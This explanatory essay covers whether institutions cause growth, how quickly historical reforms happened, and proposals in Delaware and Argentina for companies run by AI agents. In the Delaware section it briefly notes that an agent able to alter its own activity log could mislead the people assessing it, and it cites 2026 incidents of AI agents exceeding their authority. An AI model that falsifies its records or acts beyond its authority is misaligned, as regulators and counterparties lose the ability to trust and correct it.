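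The obvious possibility is that diseases such as malaria make countries poor directly. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that adults who grew up with these diseases had some immunity. Indian troops in Bengal and Madras died at yearly rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000, about the same as British troops in Britain, while British troops in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 70 to 170 per 1,000.

Even if the estimate is right, it describes how rich former colonies eventually became and does not show that secure property had to exist before a growth takeoff.

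### How good are the death records?

Albouy (2008), in a critique with the same main title, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, checked the sources and found that only 28 of the 64 countries had a death rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had given each of the other 36 a rate from somewhere they thought had similar diseases.

Some of these choices are hard to defend. French campaigns in western Mali produced three rates. The highest, 2,940 deaths per 1,000 a year, came from a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49% of a force in two months. (A yearly rate can exceed 1,000 because it is calculated as if new soldiers replaced the dead.) The study assigned the highest rate to Mali, 400 to Niger, and 280 to five countries as far away as Angola and Uganda. For sixteen Latin American countries, it took rates based on the deaths of 19 bishops and multiplied them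 by 4.25 to match those of French soldiers in Mexico.

Albouy also objects that the study mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who died of disease more often because they had worse food, water and shelter. The study used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor and have low institutional scores, which makes the link between deaths and bad institutions look stronger.

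When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and allowed for campaigns, the link almost disappeared. The method divides by the strength of that link, so its estimates become unreliable when the link is weak. In the evening-course example, if winning the lottery hardly changed who attended, the college would be dividing £100 by a number close to zero, and a small error in that number could produce almost any answer. Many of Albouy's confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data, are infinitely wide.

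*Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) replies to Albouy. It accepts that some of the African death rates were too high and caps them all at 250 per 1,000, an average that a nineteenth-century army statistician gave for West Africa. The cap strengthens the link between death rates and institutions, which holds even among the 28 countries whose data Albouy kept. Acemoglu and colleagues call it arbitrary to discard almost 60% of the sample when naval and life-insurance records also cover Latin America. They add that colonial soldiers did much the same things on "campaign" as at other times.

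Albouy had already criticized the cap for removing differences within Africa that did not fit the theory. The reply is convincing about the broad pattern, since West Africa was clearly far deadlier for Europeans than New Zealand. But if the evidence rests on contrasts that large, the many other differences between those regions are harder to rule out as explanations.

More recent statistical work has not resolved this, because it cannot correct a death rate assigned to the wrong country. *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) applies a more flexible technique to the same data and gets nearly the same result. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) reports a test that could not reject settler mortality as an instrument, though this does not prove that the instrument is valid. Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology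 and Prosperity*, finds a strong effect with incomes from 2019–23 and a different index of institutions, but he uses the original death rates.

### Did settlers bring laws or schooling?

Even perfectly accurate death rates would only show where Europeans settled, and settlers brought more than ideas about property. Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues argue in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004) that the most important thing settlers brought may have been human capital, meaning their education and skills.

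Settler mortality is more closely related to schooling than to institutions. Its correlation with average years of schooling in 2000 is −0.73, compared with −0.51 for protection from seizure and −0.54 for limits on the ruler's power. When Glaeser and colleagues used settler mortality and other instruments to compare the two explanations, schooling had a clear effect on income, but limits on rulers did not. They admit that this does not prove their case, because settlers could have affected income through other channels.

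Glaeser and colleagues also think the usual indexes fail to measure institutions, which should be lasting rules that constrain people. The seizure score instead records how a government has recently behaved. In 1984, the Soviet Union and Singapore were among the ten countries with the best scores. Iran rose from 1 to 9 between 1982 and 1997, although they know of no new rule that would have restrained its leaders. Scores for limits on the ruler also follow elections. Haiti went from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale when it elected Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1990, and back to 1 when the army removed him.

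If institutional scores improve as countries get richer, a country's average score for 1960–2000 will correlate with its growth in those years even if institutions had no effect. Glaeser and colleagues therefore used scores from the start of each decade. Limits on the ruler's power predicted later growth only in the 1980s, while initial schooling levels predicted it in most periods. Over five-year intervals, more schooling was followed by better political scores, but not the reverse.

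In 2005, Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Pierre Yared disputed the link from schooling to democracy. Both spread across much of the world in the late twentieth century, so they can appear connected even if neither caused the other. Once the four economists allowed for worldwide trends and lasting differences between countries, the link disappeared.

The two camps also disagree about what an institution is. Both use North and South Korea as evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the Koreas show private property and markets work better than central planning. Glaeser and colleagues point out that both countries were dictatorships until the 1980s, with average scores for limits on the ruler of 1.7 in the North and 2.2 in the South. By 1980 income per head was $1,589 in the South and $768 in the North. In their view, the South's rulers protected property by choice rather than because they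 were forced to.

Acemoglu would count that protection as an institution, because his definition covers property rights, public education and the way officials enforce the law. Glaeser and colleagues would call it a policy. Growth without good institutions is hard to imagine under Acemoglu's broad definition. Under the narrower one, we can ask whether people will invest when only a ruler's current preference protects them, and in South Korea they did.

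### When France changed the rules in Germany

The ideal test would be for an outsider to impose new rules on some places and leave similar places alone. French armies did something close to this in Germany after the Revolution. In much of the territory they controlled, they weakened the nobility and the guilds and established equality before the law.

In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) compared German territories that France had occupied with others it had not, 19 in all. They measured growth by the share of people living in towns, a rough proxy for income. They also built an index of how far each territory had reformed during the nineteenth century, and used French occupation as an instrument for that index.

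Towns grew faster in the areas the French had occupied, especially after 1850. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the French had broken the power of elites who opposed economic change, which helped growth once industrial opportunities arrived. This resembles Mokyr and Nye's account of Britain, in which Parliament helped by overriding opponents of new technology. In a 2009 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues add that the results do not support the idea that institutions must develop slowly at home. A country can import them, as Meiji Japan later did by choice.

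Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley reject both the statistical model and the causal claim in *The French Revolution and German Industrialization* (2016). The occupied west may have grown for reasons other than the French reforms. It included much of the coal of the Ruhr and the Saar, which became far more valuable after 1850, and the areas that France annexed could sell inside its customs border, sheltered from British competition. The reforms were also not a prerequisite, since Saxony kept its guild restrictions until the early 1860s and was still one of the first German states to industrialize. However, the comparison could understate the effect of the reforms if French pressure also led to reform in places France did not occupy. Prussia began freeing its serfs after Napoleon defeated it in 1806.

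The economist Melissa Dell compared places in Peru that were more alike. From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced communities inside a fixed boundary to send men to work in its mines. Districts just inside the boundary should otherwise resemble those just outside. Nunn (2009), in *The Importance of History for Economic Development*, reports that household consumption inside is now 32% lower, partly because of worse roads and less education. This is strong evidence that a harmful institution can keep people poor long after it has gone, but weaker evidence that good institutions start a takeoff, since neither side of the boundary industrialized early.

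### Good institutions without a takeoff

Secure property and sound finance were not enough to produce a growth takeoff in the Dutch Republic. In the seventeenth century it was the richest country in Europe, with elected assemblies dominated by merchants, reliable public debt, a stock exchange and some of the lowest interest rates on the continent. The historians Jan de Vries and Ad van der Woude called it "the first modern economy". But growth slowed in the late seventeenth century, and the Netherlands industrialized only in the second half of the nineteenth, well after Britain and Belgium.

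Those who think institutions cause growth can answer that the Dutch did grow rich, and that a narrow group of families later came to control their cities. Wars and foreign tariffs also hurt Dutch trade. These explanations are reasonable, but they imply that to sustain growth, good institutions needed other conditions, such as open markets abroad, or had to keep improving.

Song China (960–1279) had different advantages. Officials entered government through competitive examinations, people bought and sold land under written contracts, and the state issued paper money. Chinese workshops produced large amounts of iron, partly with coal. Estimates by Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li show that income per head was high under the Northern Song but had no lasting rise over the following centuries. Invaders took the north in 1127, and the Mongols completed their conquest of the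 south in 1279.

The Song case counts against the idea that markets and a capable state are enough for a growth takeoff. It provides less evidence about credible commitment, because no parliament or independent court could stop a Song emperor from seizing property. The invasions also make it impossible to know what would have happened in a longer peace.

### Takeoffs without the usual institutions

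South Korea and China are test cases for whether growth requires those institutions. South Korea grew rapidly for more than two decades before it became a democracy in the late 1980s. China's output grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after its reforms began in 1978, under a single party that controlled the courts. China added protection for private property to its constitution only in 2004 and passed a general property law in 2007.

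An elected parliament and independent courts were therefore not prerequisites for fast growth in either country. Some security was probably still needed. After 1978, Chinese families could farm individual plots and keep or sell what they produced beyond a quota, although they did not own the land. Local governments ran many of the new rural factories, and officials shared in the profits, which gave them a reason to protect the factories. These arrangements were substitutes in Gerschenkron's sense.

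Both countries were also catching up, like Gerschenkron's late industrializers, so they are good evidence about adopting technology but much weaker evidence about inventing it. A government that can see which industries worked elsewhere has less need for many independent investors to try different ideas.

Glaeser and colleagues expect political institutions to improve after a country becomes richer and better educated, as happened in South Korea. China is now far richer than South Korea was in 1980, but one party still governs it, so growth does not reliably bring limits on rulers.

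### Wages and coal

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen attributes Britain's lead mainly to wages and coal prices rather than institutions. He argues that British wages were unusually high and coal unusually cheap, so it paid to replace workers with machines and fuel. By his calculation, a spinning jenny returned roughly 38% a year in Britain but only about 2.5% in France, where labour was cheaper. French employers therefore had little reason to buy one, even if their property was secure.

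His theory also fits the Dutch, who had high wages but no comparable supply of cheap coal. It fits less well within England, where Kelly and colleagues found that textile manufacturing grew most in counties with low wages. Prices cannot be the whole explanation, because cheap coal is useful only if someone is free to build a mine, a canal or a mill.

### What each answer would predict for AI

If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, countries that use the same AI models could grow at very different rates. Acemoglu compares AI with colonization and industrialization, periods of disruption in which small differences between institutions had large effects. Countries where new firms can challenge powerful ones should gain most, while elites elsewhere may block AI or keep the benefits for themselves. Acemoglu also expects institutions and beliefs to influence which technologies people develop. For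 example, firms might automate tasks that workers do better, leaving total output lower than it could have been.

The human-capital explanation implies a better outlook for poor countries. If they mainly lack skills, AI that supplies cheap engineering, accounting and medical advice should help them most, even where courts are weak. But Glaeser and colleagues suspect that education helps growth largely through politics, because educated people are more likely to settle disputes in courts and legislatures than by force. A country that buys its expertise from an AI company would not get that political benefit.

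If a ruler's choices matter more for growth than limits on the ruler's power, an authoritarian government could have rapid AI growth just by providing land, electricity and permission to build. South Korea and China make this plausible, at least for countries that adopt AI developed elsewhere. Investors would still have to accept the risk that the next ruler would reverse the policy.

Allen's theory predicts that companies will automate first where wages are high and computing power is cheap. A country with excellent courts and low wages would adopt AI slowly, because its workers would cost less than the machines. As computing became cheaper, AI would spread to poorer countries without any change in their laws.

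If institutions mostly accompany growth, AI investment should rise first, and new rules on ownership, liability and taxation should follow as companies and voters demand them. A comparison like Dell's could help to show whether institutions cause growth instead. Researchers could compare neighbouring regions with similar wages and electricity prices but different laws, and see whether AI raises output more on one side of the border.

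## How fast have institutions changed when growth called for it?

If new rules mostly follow investment, a fast-growing economy may have to wait for them. Past waits have ranged from days to more than a century. In May 1940 the British Parliament took one day to give the government sweeping power over workers and property. Germany kept entail (inheritance rules that barred the sale of family land) until 1919, more than a century after Napoleon's Civil Code restricted it.

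### Slow rules and sudden breaks

The American economist Oliver Williamson (2000), in *The New Institutional Economics*, sorted institutions into levels by how long they usually take to change.

| Level | Examples | Usual time for a major change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customs and beliefs | Norms, traditions, religion | Centuries or millennia |
| 2. Formal rules | Constitutions, property law, courts | Decades or centuries |
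| 3. Governance | Contracts, the way firms organize work | One to ten years |
| 4. Everyday adjustment | Prices, wages, output | Continuous |

Each level limits the one below it. A London landowner and a builder might have agreed on a 99-year lease (level 3), but they could not sign it until an estate act changed the rules on the land (level 2). Lower levels also influence higher ones, though Williamson mostly leaves this out.

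His timescales are rough orders of magnitude, and he supports them with examples rather than data. The European Union, for instance, was still in its early stages after fifty years. He suspects that customs change slowly partly because nobody designed them and many other arrangements have come to depend on them.

Formal rules can change much faster after a civil war, a military occupation, a financial crisis or a threat from abroad. Williamson's examples include the Glorious Revolution and Japan's Meiji reforms. He adds that such opportunities are rare and that reformers often fail to use them.

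Roland (2004), in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions*, also distinguishes institutions by whether they change gradually or suddenly. Slow-moving institutions, such as social norms, change a little at a time, and nobody has the authority to replace them. Fast-moving institutions, such as electoral rules, can stay the same for generations and then change overnight, because a government or revolutionaries can decide to replace them. Law falls in between, because a parliament can replace a law in a day, but the new one works only if officials enforce it and people accept it.

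"Fast-moving" therefore means that an institution can change suddenly, not that it usually changes quickly. Roland compares the process to an earthquake, in which pressure builds along a fault for years before the ground suddenly moves. Similarly, beliefs about who should govern can shift for decades while the constitution stays the same, until a lost war or an empty treasury makes the constitution collapse.

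This explains how a long delay can end in sudden reform, but it does not help much with forecasting, because nobody can measure the pressure. The *Introduction to the symposium on crisis and persistence* notes that institutions have sometimes survived major crises, and suggests that informal institutions can help stabilize them.

Roland expects change to be rarer and more abrupt where a few people hold most of the power. English kings had to share power with lords and later with Parliament, and the political system adjusted in small steps. French kings gained absolute power, and major political change came only with the Revolution.

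### How long reforms took

| Reform | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria: end of serfdom in practice | 1781 | 1848 | 67 |
| Spain: abolition of entail | 1804 | 1841 | 37 |
| Italy: abolition of entail | 1804 | 1865 | 61 |
| Germany: abolition of entail | 1804 | 1919 | 115 |
| Japan: abolition of feudal domains | 1868 | 1871 | 3 |
| Japan: end of samurai stipends | 1868 | 1876 | 8 |
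| Japan: written constitution | 1868 | 1889 | 21 |
| Japan: civil code | 1868 | 1898 | 30 |
| Britain: conscription in the First World War | 1914 | 1916 | about 1.5 |
| Britain: state control of labour and property | 1939 | 1940 | under 1 |
| United States: income tax deducted from wages | 1941 | 1943 | about 1.5 |

The dates for Austria and the end dates for entail come from Works in Progress. The entail rows start in 1804, when Napoleon's Civil Code gave other countries a model to copy. The Japanese rows start when reformers overthrew the old government, and the wartime rows start when each country entered the war. Each row ends when the new rule became law or took effect, except for Austria's, which starts with the law and ends when it began to matter.

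Other starting points would give different results. Counting from 1858, when Japan signed unequal treaties with Western powers, would add ten years to each Japanese row. Parliament gave the British government new powers over labour only twelve days after the event that prompted them, Germany's invasion of France in May 1940. The table also leaves out reforms that never happened, so it can't be used to work out how long reform takes on average.

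### Why entail lasted so long

Works in Progress argues that monarchs' attempts to reform property and taxation failed because they depended on landowners who did not believe the reforms would leave them better off. In 1746, Spain's Fernando VI tried to replace a complicated tax system with a single income tax, but nobles, the church and town oligarchies blocked him. In France, the Parlement of Paris opposed the minister Turgot's reforms of property and taxation in 1776.

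A ruler could also announce a reform without carrying it out. Joseph II of Austria abolished formal serfdom in 1781, but the crown went on enforcing landlords' privileges, which kept former serfs tied to the estates until 1848.

Spain's liberals abolished entail in 1820, during a brief period in power. The king restored it after he regained absolute rule, and the final law came only in 1841. In Germany, the 1919 constitution required the end of entail, but some entailed estates survived until a national law of 1938. The table gives a single end date for each reform, so it leaves out Spain's reversal and Germany's delay.

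English landowners gained a general power to sell settled land only in 1882, later than in Spain or Italy. Before then, Parliament released estates one at a time through individual acts, with the support of the families concerned, which gave the most valuable projects an early way around the law. Works in Progress credits England with much faster reform because of these acts, but that is true only for the families who obtained one.

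Faster general reform could also do harm. Napoleon restricted entail without landowners' consent, and in the territories where he did so, heirs divided estates into plots too small to farm efficiently, which entail had been designed to prevent.

### Japan after 1868

Japan's reformers had an unusually strong reason to hurry. Under the treaties of 1858, Japan could not set its own tariffs freely, and foreigners accused of crimes there faced their own consuls instead of Japanese judges. Many Japanese leaders feared colonization would follow. In 1868 an alliance led by two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, in the emperor's name.

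More than 250 Japanese lords still ran their own domains, each with its own taxes and soldiers. In 1869 the lords formally returned their land to the emperor but stayed on as governors. Two years later, after gathering several thousand troops in Tokyo, the new government abolished the domains and replaced them with prefectures. It compensated the former lords by giving each a tenth of his old domain's revenue as personal income and taking over many of the domains' debts.

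The samurai, the hereditary warrior class, were harder to deal with. They and their families made up roughly one in twenty Japanese, and their stipends took a large share of the budget. The government introduced conscription in 1873, which ended their special role as soldiers. In 1876 it replaced the stipends with interest-bearing bonds, which greatly reduced most samurai's income. Tens of thousands rebelled in Satsuma the following year, and the new conscript army defeated them.

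Farmers also received new property rights. From 1873 officials gave landholders title certificates and charged them a cash tax of 3% of the land's assessed value, in place of feudal dues often paid in rice. After rural protests, the government cut the rate to 2.5% in 1877. Officials finished surveying the country's land in about 1881.

The reformers saved time by sending missions abroad and choosing among foreign systems that already worked. But borrowing was much slower for family and property law. The French jurist Gustave Boissonade helped draft a civil code that the government issued in 1890. Critics said it would destroy loyalty and respect for parents, and the new parliament postponed it. The code that took effect in 1898 drew more on German law and kept the authority of the head of the household, which lasted until the American occupation after 1945.

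This partly supports Roland, who doubts that countries can successfully import institutions that do not fit their culture. He notes that European institutions worked well in colonies where Europeans settled but generally failed to produce growth in Africa. Japan is a strong counterexample to a general rule against importing institutions, but its leaders chose what to import, adapted it, and moved most slowly where foreign rules conflicted with beliefs about the family.

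The delay in adopting a civil code does not seem to have held up industry much. Japan's manufactured exports surged before the code took effect, so firms evidently managed with older customs and individual laws. But Western governments would not give up their citizens' legal privileges until Japan had Western-style codes, so the code may have mattered more for diplomacy than for growth.

### What war made possible

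Britain took almost eighteen months to adopt conscription in the First World War, because it had always relied on volunteers and many politicians opposed compulsion. In the Second World War, Parliament passed a general conscription law on the first day. By then it had its own earlier law as a model, and few people still thought volunteers would be enough.

The American income tax shows how much a fast reform can depend on slower ones. About 4 million people paid the tax in 1939, and more than 40 million did by 1945. Most of the new taxpayers were wage earners, who could not easily save for a large bill the following year. In 1943 Congress therefore required employers to deduct the tax from each paycheck. Employers had been deducting contributions for Social Security pensions since 1937, so they already kept the necessary records and were used to making deductions.

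The change would have forced people to pay two years' tax at once, the previous year's bill and the current year's as they earned. Congress avoided this by cancelling 75% of one year's bill for most taxpayers. As in Japan, compensation made the reform easier to accept, although the government also had the power to impose it.

The speed at which institutions changed in wartime is a doubtful guide to how fast they would change for peacetime growth. People accept controls more readily when an enemy threatens them and they expect the controls to end. Most of Britain's wartime controls did end, though food rationing lasted until 1954. An AI boom might create similar urgency if governments feared falling behind a rival. If it only promised higher incomes, people who expected to lose their jobs or land would have less reason to accept the changes.

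### Electric motors in old factories

Even when the law permits a new technology, firms have to reorganize to use it well. American factories took about 45 years to switch from steam to electric power.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Workers had to place machines in rows along the shafts, and all the shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if only a few machines were in use (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). If a main shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

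Early users of electricity replaced the engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. From the late 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. The last step, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put the factory on one floor, and alter one department without stopping the others.

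The economic historian Paul David (1990) pointed to this delay at a time when many economists wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. The table combines his figure for the spread of motors in 1899 with later figures from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) and productivity estimates that Devine reports. Both productivity columns are indexed to 1879 = 100.

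| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year between 1899 and 1919, as electricity came to supply more than half of factory power, and by 5.6% a year over the next decade. Output per unit of capital fell in the first period and rose by about half in the second. Explosive growth at an ordinary saving rate would need a much larger increase, roughly fourfold.

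Managers had good reasons to wait before electrifying their factories. David and Wright argue that scrapping a working factory was unprofitable, and that adding electric motors to an old building captured only some of the benefits. Many firms did not build fully electric plants until the 1920s, when investment conditions were good.

Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, so a factory owner who electrified earlier might have paid far more for power. The price fell partly because regulation of utilities largely passed from town governments to states. Holding companies could then raise money for large regional networks.

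Reorganization was not the only cause of the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave employers a reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which electricity and higher wages could explain equally well. Stronger evidence for electricity is that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more.

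### French cotton mills and trial and error

Cotton spinning is a better test, because producers had to reorganize as soon as they adopted the new machines. Spinners had worked at home, often on wheels that belonged to a merchant. The new machines needed water or steam power and closer supervision, so owners had to bring workers into mills. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) studies this change in France, using government surveys of individual plants from 1806 and around 1840.

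Nobody in France knew how best to build a mill. It had to be wide enough for one worker to tend two spinning mules placed back to back, strong enough to withstand the vibration, and light enough inside for workers to see the thread, since cotton dust burned easily and made lamps dangerous. Paying by the piece no longer made sense when the speed of the whole production line determined how much each person produced. In a sample of 148 early mill owners, 62.5% came from trade, banking or commercial jobs and had probably never run a factory.

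In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the gap had narrowed to 3.2 times. Productivity grew by 3.9% a year at the 10th percentile and only 1% at the 90th, so most of the gains came from the least productive mills disappearing.

Juhász and colleagues report average productivity growth of 82% over the 34 years. That figure is a difference in logarithms, so it understates the growth they found. Output per worker rose to about 2.3 times its initial level, or by roughly 2.4% a year.

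That average alone does not show that reorganization held cotton mills back, since productivity in metallurgy grew almost as fast and metalworkers had been organized in plants for centuries. But good and bad metalworks improved at similar rates, as did good and bad paper mills. Only cotton spinning had a large group of very unproductive plants that later disappeared, as one would expect if many owners had guessed wrong about how to run a new kind of factory.

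Mill designs support this explanation. Early owners seem to have chosen the number of floors and the shape of the floor plan almost at random, while later mills were built much more alike. In 1806, mills near very productive ones were more productive, probably because owners copied their neighbours and hired the same engineers. That advantage had disappeared by 1840, when the knowledge had spread.

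Mills that opened later also did better in 1806, even after Juhász and colleagues accounted for their newer machines. If the main difficulty had been learning to operate the machines, older mills should have had the advantage. But the surveys cover only two points in time, with wars and a trade blockade in between, and Juhász and colleagues call the link between reorganization and the disappearance of bad mills suggestive.

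The failing mills rarely improved; most closed and were replaced by better-designed ones. A single firm may change its contracts or its layout within the one to ten years that Williamson gives for governance, but an industry can take a generation to discover which arrangement works. An AI company could shorten that time by copying a successful way of organizing work to many sites at once, but it would first have to find one. If existing firms adapt as poorly as the early mills did, the pace of change would depend on how easily new firms can open and old ones can close.

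## Can AI agents own property, sign contracts and run firms?

AI systems generally lack legal capacity, which is the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Adults have it, and so do companies, because the law gives them legal personhood, the status of a holder of rights and duties. AI systems generally lack that status too, so an AI system that found a better way to run a factory could not open a firm to try it out.

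The legal status of AI agents has begun to matter because businesses now use them. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software, payments or machines. An agent can choose a supplier, agree on a price and send the money. But the agent never owns the money, and the contract binds the person or company it acts for. Lawmakers in Delaware and Argentina are considering whether to allow companies run by AI agents, while other US states have passed laws against AI personhood.

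### Who is bound when software makes a deal

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human looks at the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

A company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers, and the passenger took a complaint to a Canadian tribunal. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

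Cases that depend on what someone knew are harder. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led other customers' accounts to buy ether from a trading firm's program at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were an obvious mistake, which could have made the contracts void if the trading firm had known about it. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, and upheld a ruling that Quoine had broken its contract. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but less well for an AI agent whose decisions its developer could not have predicted.

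### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 and 2015 that software could get most of the benefits of legal personhood without new laws. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a type of US company whose owners, called members, are usually not liable for its debts. An ordinary Delaware corporation must have human directors, but an LLC's members can largely decide how to run it.

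In Bayern's scheme, someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then signs an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which requires the LLC to act on a particular program's output. Finally, the founder puts money into the company and resigns. The LLC is still a legal person and still owns the money, but it has no members, so the program controls it even though the program is not a legal person itself.

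The weak point is the resignation, because the model law that many states follow dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Another version of the idea avoids the problem by using two LLCs, each the only member of the other.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI, thinks Bayern misreads these laws. He argues that the laws, taken as a whole, are written for LLCs that have members, and that judges would be reluctant to let a founder create a new kind of legal person through a drafting gap. Delaware's own LLC law seems to rule out the simple version of Bayern's scheme, because a company without members dissolves unless someone steps in to continue it. No court appears to have tested the scheme.

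In 2018 Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, called for bans on businesses run by algorithms because he thought they would mostly be useful for crime, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). He also worried that such businesses would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware wants to authorize such companies openly, though with an owner. According to Arab48's *ولاية ديلاوير الأميركيّة تدرس الاعتراف بشركات يديرها الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), its proposal draws on a 2023 paper in *Science* that found that some states' laws do not expressly forbid AI systems from running companies. John Nay, who co-wrote that paper, now heads Norm AI, which sells AI legal services. In July 2026 he and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the plan in a Fortune article (2026).

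The new entity would be an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage its daily business, and at the agent's direction the AIC could hold and sell property, take on debts, and sue or be sued. It would need no directors or employees. Its single member, either a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately capitalized.

The member would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless the member failed to provide enough capital or used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. Al Bayan's *لا بشر على كرسي المدير.. ديلاوير تختبر شركات يقودها الذكاء الاصطناعي بالكامل* mentions a further exception for some cases in which the member knows that the AIC is acting outside its lawful purposes. If an AIC with $500,000 ordered $2 million of parts and could not pay, the supplier could claim the $500,000. It could pursue the member for the rest only by showing that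 an exception applied, for example that $500,000 was not enough capital.

AICs could operate only within a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can relax ordinary rules. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) says the sandbox would last 30 months, with most individual tests limited to 24, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court would decide which companies to admit. The Chief Justice might later hear an appeal involving a company the committee had admitted. Applicants could ask the committee to exempt them from any Delaware regulation, legal provision or licensing requirement, according to Spotlight Delaware.

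Operators would have to build limits on an AIC's activities into its software before it started work. The agent would check each action against those limits and keep a log for a lawyer to review. It would also have to tell the businesses it dealt with that it was autonomous. Officials could suspend the AIC, cancel its legal status or ask a court to dissolve it. Fasken points out that these checks depend on accurate records, and that an agent able to alter its own log could mislead the people assessing it.

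The draft also contains presumptions about what an AI agent knows and intends. Courts would need rules like these because fraud claims, for example, usually require proof that someone knew a statement was false. Fasken considers it uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

Banking is the only line of business off limits to artificial intelligence companies (AICs). Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that AICs in the trial would not do business with the general public. That would protect consumers from bad deals, but not people harmed by an AIC they never dealt with.

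### Who wants the AIC, and where the bill stands

Delaware has a financial interest in the plan. Fees and taxes from the more than two million companies incorporated there bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been luring some of those companies away. The Secretary of State has said that revenue from AICs is part of the rationale. Norm AI has an interest as well, since the state paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media.

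Patibanda-Sanchez says the state wants to define where liability falls, not to let owners escape it, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" (*Financial Times*, quoted in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*). Stephanie Hansen, a state senator on Delaware's AI Commission, told Delaware News earlier that the project would put the state ahead of others, but the 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority have made her more cautious.

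On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, requesting all his administration's documents on the plan by 9 November. Comer said he was concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for harm. Meyer, a Democrat, noted that the letter had arrived days before an election and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Delaware does not appear to have published a reply. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* suggests that the letter could be a step towards federal limits on what states may do about AI.

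*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house to pass. At the end of October, the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. By 30 November, the draft was awaiting the legislative session that begins in January 2027.

### Argentina's automated company

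Argentina's proposal is broader. It is part of a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law, and it would apply nationwide with no trial period. Federico Sturzenegger, President Javier Milei's deregulation minister, defended the proposal before a Senate committee in June 2026 (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the main clause, Article 14, under which a company of any type in the bill would count as an "automated company" if it pursued its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needed no employees or other human staff for ordinary operations. The company would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its systems caused to others. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites University of Buenos Aires researchers who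 say the original text also allowed AI agents to sit on boards of directors. The bill would also recognize decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members govern them partly through code on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger.

Several experts told senators that automated companies would leave nobody to blame. Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports a warning from a judge and a prosecutor that current law allows no liability for fraud or fraudulent bankruptcy without an identifiable human. The warning goes too far for ordinary debts, since Article 14 lets a victim claim against the company's assets. It is much stronger for crimes, because nobody can imprison a company. Argentina's main industrial association asked the Senate to drop both automated companies and DAOs.

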